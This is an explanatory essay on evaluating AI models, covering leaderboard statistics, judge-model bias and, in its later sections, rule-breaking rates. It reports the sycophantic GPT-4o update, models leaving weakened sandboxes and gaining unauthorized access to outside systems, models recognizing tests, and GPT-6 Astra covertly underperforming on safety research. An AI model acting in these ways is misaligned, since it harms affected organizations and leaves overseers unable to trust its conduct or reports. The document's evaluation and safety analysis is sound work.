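Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise, since the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer allowed to choose would publish 1069. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did like one more than the other.

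The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. A summary of the simulation by Singh and colleagues gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table.

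Arena's figure measures the inflation from luck, which fades as new votes come in. If the winning variant starts with 3,000 votes and gets 3,000 more after its release, the inflation halves. Any advantage from real differences between variants remains. Arena considers this a benefit, because testing helps developers find their best model. But testing selects the variant that wins the most votes, and the Maverick case showed that a developer can tune a model for votes.

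Arena also says that any developer may test as many variants as Arena's system can handle, and that it published its rules for such tests in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and suspect that only some developers knew of the option. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. It has not adopted the researchers' main recommendation, to publish every variant's score, so developers can still test several variants and see the results privately.

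The dispute is also about data. Large developers receive many more of the visitors' prompts because more of their models appear in battles. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by a judge model, so the experiment did not measure how much the model's rating from human votes would rise.

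### Separating style from substance

Voters respond to more than whether an answer is correct. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge a sample of battles that users had already voted on, without knowing which models had written the answers, and to check the facts with a search engine. The original voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pair of models and 90% on another. Chiang and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

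When voters overlook errors, models can look closer in quality than they are. GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the sampled battles against Llama-2-13B according to the voters, but 87% and 89% according to the two experts. Its lead was about 250 rating points based on the voters' judgments and 330 to 370 based on the experts'.

Length and formatting also affect votes. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added them to the Bradley–Terry model. If $P$ is the chance that A wins, the version with length alone is

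$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's rating in units of 174 points, $\ell$ is the length of an answer in tokens, and $\gamma$ is the effect of length. The software estimates $\gamma$ and the ratings together from the votes. Dividing by the total length makes 40 tokens against 20 a large difference and 520 against 500 a tiny one. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold type and lists.

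Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.23, and one model always writes 600 tokens where the other writes 200. The last term is then 0.115, or 20 points. If the models have equal $\beta$, the vote would split 53 to 47 in favor of the longer answers, but the corrected ranking would show a tie. When Li and colleagues applied the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

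The correction assumes that nothing except a model's general strength makes an answer both longer and better. Li and colleagues give a counterexample. On a reasoning question, explaining each step makes an answer both longer and more useful. The regression then attributes some of that usefulness to length, so the model gets less credit than it deserves. Li and colleagues suggest randomized trials to separate the effect of length from that of usefulness.

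The formula also uses one value of $\gamma$ for every kind of request. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the operators went back to uncorrected ratings for web-search answers, because style had a different effect there.

This kind of correction can remove only the effects of features that someone has chosen to count. When the operators corrected for style, the experimental Maverick dropped from second place to fifth, still far above the published version, which placed 32nd. Some of the remaining advantage may have come from its tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone to the regression, but the same uncertainty remained, because cheerful answers might also be better ones.

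### A flattering update that users liked

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in the same month shows that people can approve of answers that are bad for them. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to the model in ChatGPT, and on April 28 it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

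Before the full release, the update had generally scored well on sets of test questions, and OpenAI had tried it with a small number of users. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use indicated that they liked the new version. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update based on the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

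The same kind of approval had also helped to train the model, because one of several changes in the update was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company did not publish the trial's numbers or a separate test of each change, so it is unknown how much the user ratings contributed.

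After many more people had used the update for a few days, their feedback also contributed to the decision to withdraw it. The conflict is therefore partly between a quick reaction to one reply and a judgment formed over time. An Arena vote is closer to the first, since people cast it just after reading two answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

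### Judge models as a substitute for voters

To save time and money, evaluators often replace the voters with a judge model. Choosing the better of two answers is harder for a judge model than checking one answer against a reference. In the battles that Chiang and colleagues rechecked, GPT-4 agreed with the site's voters 76% of the time. It agreed with the experts 76% to 81% of the time, about as often as the voters did.

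But judge models also have biases. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a 2023 study that reported high agreement between judge models and people, but also found that the judges tended to prefer an answer because of its position, because it was longer, or because they had written it.

Position bias is the easiest to correct. An evaluator can show the judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. People can have this bias too. In May 2026, Arena found that votes from one part of its site favored the answer on the left, and it added a term to its regression to account for this.

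Evaluators can adjust for length with the same regression they use for human votes, under the same assumption. Model judges can also favor style over the qualities an evaluator wants to measure. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment, the degree to which a model behaves as people intend.

A judge's bias toward its own answers is harder to establish, because a strong model may rate its answers highly because they are better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that seven of ten recent judges scored their own selections higher than other models' selections, but it found no significant self-preference after accounting for quality and for two judges that barely distinguished good from bad.

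*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reached a different result on medical questions by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges did. This happened even when the models' names were hidden, and showing the names reduced the effect by about 8%. Removing the detailed grading instructions did not weaken it.

The two results may be compatible. A model that has wrongly learned that a drug is safe will recommend it, and will then approve the recommendation when acting as judge, even if it doesn't favor its own writing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates shared mistakes from self-preference by comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from an equally capable model. If the rates are 40% and 38%, only two percentage points are self-preference.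 The whole effect still matters for ranking models, because a judge will overrate a model that shares its mistakes even without self-preference. Using judges from other developers reduces the problem, but doesn't help with mistakes that most models share.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

An evaluator can also measure a judge's error rates and correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts from a judge that accepts 90% of the answers people consider correct and 30% of those they consider incorrect. A model that is right half the time gets a score of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. A model that is right 90% of the time gets 84%. Because the first score is too high and the second too low, a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 24.

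The correction reverses this calculation. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that the judge accepts, $q_1$ the share of correct answers it accepts, and $q_0$ the share of incorrect answers it rejects, then the estimate of the true share is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For the first model this gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.50. The evaluator estimates $q_0$ and $q_1$ by having people label some of the answers the judge graded.

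Lee and colleagues tested the method on Arena battles, treating the human votes as the truth and using a tenth of them to measure the judge's errors. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models. But the 95% intervals for a model's win rate were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, far too wide to distinguish a 53% win rate from 50%.

The human labels used to correct the judge might have been more useful on their own. Lee and colleagues compared the corrected scores from seven judges with win rates estimated directly from the same number of human votes. On the Arena data, the direct estimate was more precise than every judge's corrected score, although Claude Opus 4.6's came close.

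Their formula implies that a judge with equal error rates in both directions must match people's verdicts at least 85% of the time before the correction can have a net benefit, even with unlimited judge grades. That is hard to meet in Arena battles, where two experts may agree only 79% of the time. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition.

The correction also requires the judge's error rates to be the same on labeled and unlabeled answers. A judge that favors long answers will wrongly accept more answers from a long-winded model, so an evaluator should measure the judge's error rates separately for each model, which takes more labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that mistakes in the labels also carry over. If the labelers like flattery, the corrected judge will reproduce that preference.

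### The case for asking people

For some requests, no measure of quality is more authoritative than a reader's preference. Chiang and colleagues found that most disagreements between their two experts came from prompts with no right answer, where either reply could reasonably be called better. Better fact-checking would not settle which of two poems is better. If the readers are the people the poem is for, their judgments are $q$ itself, in the notation used earlier. Arena's visitors may not be those people, since Chiang and colleagues expect them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers.

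Comparisons are also more stable than absolute ratings. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. In the 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The increase persisted when the study followed the same voters over time and when it controlled for the language and difficulty of the prompts.

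Yet among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. People had become harder to satisfy but still preferred the same models. So a score out of ten may not mean the same thing in 2024 as it did in 2023, but a preference between two answers probably does.

Preference data are most useful when the voters resemble the eventual users and are able to judge the answers. A publisher choosing between two models to write bedtime stories could have parents read a story from each without knowing which model wrote which. About 190 votes would give the publisher an even chance of detecting a 50-point lead. A hospital choosing a model to answer questions about drug doses would need pharmacists to check the answers, because patients can't tell from a clear and friendly reply whether the dose is right.

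## Measuring conduct: how often a model breaks a rule

A hospital that lets a model work inside its computer systems also needs to know whether the model will stay within the limits the hospital sets. Evaluators usually measure this as a rate. They put the model in many situations, count how often it breaks a rule, and divide by the number of situations.

Anthropic reported rates of this kind in November 2026. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer system where an agent can use only the files, programs and connections it has been given. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports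 that the test included more than 1,800 scenarios.

### Which differences could be chance

With 1,800 independent scenarios, the usual formula for a standard error gives these figures:

| Model | Rate | Scenarios out of 1,800 | Standard error | Gap from Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 56 | 0.4 points | |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 59 | 0.4 points | 0.3 standard errors |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 92 | 0.5 points | 3.0 standard errors |
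| Mythos 5 | 39% | 702 | 1.1 points | 29 standard errors |

Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by three or four scenarios, which could easily be due to chance. The same difference in rates would reach 1.96 standard errors only with about 60,000 scenarios per model.

Sonnet's higher rate looks real in the table, but the scenarios are probably not independent. Evaluators tend to build large sets of scenarios by varying a few setups, and a model that leaves the sandbox in one variation may leave it in most of the others. Miller's correction for this clustering tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP. The same increase here would shrink Sonnet's gap to one standard error and leave Mythos 5's at almost ten. If every model faced the same scenarios, a paired comparison could recover some of the lost precision. Under any of these assumptions, chance can't explain the difference between Mythos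 5 and the newer models.

### What counts as breaking the rule

Anthropic has explained in more detail how it built a similar test, Siren. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) introduced it in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* as a check on new models before release. Siren has 26 kinds of weakened sandbox. In each scenario, the model gets a routine software task that would be easier with a file, a credential or an imitation internet service outside the sandbox. The instructions never permit the model to leave. They may add a deadline, a warning about the cost of failure, or a request to search thoroughly. The combinations give more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, about 65 for each kind of sandbox. A second, secure sandbox around the weakened one protects real systems.

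*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) distinguishes three behaviors that Siren records: reaching outside the sandbox or trying to, using what is there, and using it without any reasonable authorization. Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models reached outside or tried to in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but used something without authorization in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Mythos 5 used something without authorization in 25.8% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. A reporter could therefore correctly say either that the new models reach outside their sandboxes, or try to, in up to a third of scenarios or that they misbehave in fewer than 2%.

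Small edits to the instructions also changed the rates. According to Faisal, removing the deadlines and cost warnings changed how often models reached outside by at most six points. Removing sentences that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly and report what it had checked, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. The newer models' rates under the full instructions were only 21% to 32%, so most of those cases seem to have depended on the removed sentences. When Anthropic instead named the type of sandbox and listed six rules about its boundary, models reached outside 68% to 96% less often.

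### No list of real situations

A score on MMLU also depends on which questions the exam's creators chose, but everyone can agree to treat those questions as the exam. A hospital has no such use for a rate on Anthropic's scenarios. It wants the rate in its own work, which is an average over all the situations the model will meet there:

$$R = \sum_s w(s)\,r(s)$$

Here $w(s)$ is the share of real use that situation $s$ makes up, and $r(s)$ is the model's chance of breaking the rule in that situation. A test estimates $r(s)$ only for the situations it includes. Nobody has a complete list of the remaining situations, and $w(s)$ changes whenever people find new uses for a model.

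Suppose a model breaks a rule in 3% of tempting situations and 0.001% of ordinary ones. If one use in 10,000 is tempting, it breaks the rule about 13 times in a million uses. If one in 100 is tempting, it breaks the rule about 310 times. The same test result fits both cases, which is why Anthropic warns against reading Siren's rates as the frequency of escapes in real use. The tests also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that both products use the same underlying model, and that Fable, the version open to everyone, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Knowing the weights therefore would not be enough to determine how often a product breaks a rule.

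Reported rates for a single model, such as Mythos 5.1, can differ widely. Anthropic reports that one class of unwanted actions by the model occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, less than a thousandth of the 12.7% in Siren. The two figures count different kinds of action, but most of the gap is probably because ordinary work rarely resembles a trap.

Rates of real incidents also depend on the denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. After finding a fourth elsewhere, it scanned 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million with signs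 of internet access, and a closer review found no other incidents as serious. Four incidents amount to one in 2.3 million flagged transcripts, or one in 120 million scanned. All four came from tests built by the same partner, which had connected Claude to the internet by mistake, so they are weak evidence of how often independent failures occur.

A test of risky work can give a much higher rate. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. This rate of 21% (95% Wilson interval 11% to 35%) applies only to that exercise.

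Comparing companies is harder still, because they differ in the threats they test, the judges they use and the number of attempts they allow. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no broad safety protocol that evaluators apply consistently to the leading models. The number of attempts alone can change a result greatly. A model that breaks a rule in 3.1% of independent attempts has a 27% chance of breaking it at least once in ten attempts.

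### What zero failures can rule out

With all of Anthropic's protective measures in place, five of the six models in Siren had no cases of unauthorized use. Zero cases in a test don't mean a rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

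Statisticians call this the rule of three. For Siren's 1,700 scenarios, the rule puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 0.18%. The sixth model, Mythos 5, had a rate of 0.1%, or one or two scenarios. That is below the limit, so the test can't show that the other five models were any better under these conditions.

If a model never breaks a rule in a thousand trials, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If people use the model a million times a day in similar situations, that could mean 3,000 violations a day. Ruling out more than one a day would take about three million trials without a violation.

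The rule assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the thousand trials are 20 scenarios repeated 50 times each, and the scenario fully determines what the model does. The evaluator then has only 20 independent observations, and the true rate could be as high as 14%. The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every violation. If they catch only half, a clean result is consistent with a rate twice as high.

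Access to the weights helps little in measuring how often a model breaks a rule. An evaluator can compute the exact probability of one forbidden command, but the model can break the same rule with many other commands and at many points in a long task. Listing every possible violation is as impractical as listing every correct wording of an answer.

### When the model recognizes a test

Even a very large test can give the wrong rate if the model behaves differently in tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition may appear in the model's written reasoning or be detectable only in its internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes it from evaluation invariance, which is behaving the same way whether or not the situation seems to be a test. If a model is fully invariant, its awareness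 does not distort the measured rate.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes AISI's test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 for awareness. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Considering this possibility doesn't mean the model believed it, and the belief may not affect what the model does. An employee who suspects that an odd email is a security drill may still report it as she would any other.

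Mythos 5.2's low rate of sandbox violations could therefore still be correct, but the 96% shows how little such a test may reveal about the model's conduct when it doesn't consider whether it is being tested. Suppose the same percentage applied to Anthropic's 1,800 scenarios. The model would have considered whether it was being tested in 1,728 of them and not in the other 72. It broke the rule in 56 of the 1,800 scenarios. Anywhere from none to all of those 56 could be among the 72, so its violation rate in the 72 could be anywhere from 0% to 78%.

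Comparing the two groups of scenarios directly would not isolate the effect of awareness either, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also offer the strongest incentive to break the rule. A better experiment would run the same scenario with and without the details that make it look artificial.

Recognizing a test could also make conduct worse, because a model may take more risks if it believes nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's hacking exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. The people targeted in the original incident were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. Good conduct from a model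 that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because the suspicion may have caused it.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognize tests. 杨 adds that Anthropic hasn't fully established what caused the improvement in Siren, although training on boundaries may have contributed.

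### What internal activity can add

Access to a model's internals can reveal some awareness of being tested that its text doesn't show. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an automated investigator examine each transcript of a behavioral audit with interpretability tools, which translate internal activity into a readable form. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the tools' output connects the awareness to a concrete choice the model made.

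| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

The 43% doesn't contradict AISI's 96%, because it requires a link to a choice and comes from different scenarios.

These figures allow a rough check on the dispute. If we make the extreme assumption that awareness prevents every violation, and also assume that the audit percentages apply to Siren, then Mythos 5.1's 12.7% came entirely from the 65% of scenarios without awareness. Its violation rate in those scenarios would be 19.5%. If Mythos 5.2 differed only in being aware 43% of the time, its overall rate would be 57% of 19.5%, or 11.1%. Its actual rate was at most 1.6%, so on these assumptions the rise in awareness explains little of the improvement. That favors training as the main cause, but the argument fails if Siren's scenarios look much more like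 tests to Mythos 5.2 than the audit's did.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the effect of awareness on Mythos 5.2's behavior, neither its direction nor its size. A connection to some choice could mean that the model refused a harmful request because it expected an examiner, or only that it added a remark about the setting. The scores also depend on how accurately the tools translate the internal activity, and on a judge model that may misread it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

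Researchers with access to the weights can weaken an internal pattern that seems to represent being tested, rerun the same scenarios, and see whether the model breaks the rule more or less often. This would measure the pattern's effect on the rate, not just its correlation with it. But weakening the pattern may disturb other things the model does, so they would also need to rerun the scenarios with unrelated patterns weakened, for comparison.

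### Able but unwilling

A model's willingness to do a task can affect its capability scores as well as how often it breaks rules. In OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), GPT-6 Astra worked on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research, and about 16% when the work was framed as research to make models more capable. Its output did not disclose that it was doing worse work on the safety tasks.

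If the framing left the model's ability unchanged, the lower score reflected only about five eighths of what it could do. Someone who saw only that score would have had no reason to suspect this. Even the 16% is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability, because it may have held back there too. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap, which suggests that the safety versions were not simply harder. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but did not find the exact cause.

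Refusals are a more visible form of unwillingness. When Llama 2 7B Chat scored zero on one MMLU subject, anyone who read its replies could see that it had refused every question. When the replies don't reveal poor effort, it looks like lack of skill. Evaluators can check for it by describing the same task in several ways, as OpenAI did, or by training the model on the task before testing it.

Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. This result is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring could have detected sandbagging. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed sandbagging in GPT-6 Astra, and the matched tasks revealed its extent.

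### Does a model have an opinion to measure?

Researchers also use questionnaires to measure models' opinions on politics or values. If a model changes its answer to a factual question, at least one of its answers was wrong. Opinion questions have no answer key, so researchers can check only whether the model keeps giving the same answer.

In July 2026, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared the two kinds of question. They gave models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families three sets of factual questions, including MMLU, and three sets of opinion questions, including items from the World Values Survey, which researchers use to study people. They changed each prompt in seven ways meant to preserve its meaning and used a temperature of 0. For each question and type of change, consistency is the share of versions that got the most common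 answer:

$$C_i = \frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i}$$

Here $n_i(y)$ is the number of versions of question $i$ that got answer $y$, and $N_i$ is the number of versions with a valid answer. Consistency averaged 0.849 on factual questions and 0.787 on opinions.

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout and punctuation | 0.873 | 0.743 |
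| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Reordering the options had by far the largest effect. The resulting consistency of 0.328 is not much higher than the 0.25 that a model would score if it always chose the first of four options and each option came first equally often. This row needs caution, though, because the paper explains how it matched substituted labels to their original options, but for reordered options it mentions only keeping track of the correct answer, where there is one. If it compared only the letters chosen on opinion questions, and not the options they stood for, a model whose opinion never changed would have looked inconsistent.

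Leaving that row out raises the averages to 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for opinions. This narrows the gap, and most of what remains comes from layout, labels and paraphrases. Stated opinions were therefore fairly stable when only a word or the spelling changed, and less stable when the question looked different on the page.

Greedy decoding may exaggerate the instability, because a tiny change can flip the answer when "agree" and "disagree" are almost equally probable. A researcher with the logits can distinguish such a flip from a swing between 95% and 5%, although the most probable first letter may not match the answer the model would write.

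A researcher can reasonably attribute an opinion to a model when its answer stays the same across changes of wording, layout and order, and also appears when the model writes freely. Kamal and colleagues didn't test free writing. For other questions, a researcher can report only how often the model gives each answer across a stated set of prompts. Consistency alone isn't enough to show an opinion, since a model that chose "neutral" every time would be perfectly consistent.

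Even a stable opinion may predict a model's conduct poorly. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently carried out attacks in simulated situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.
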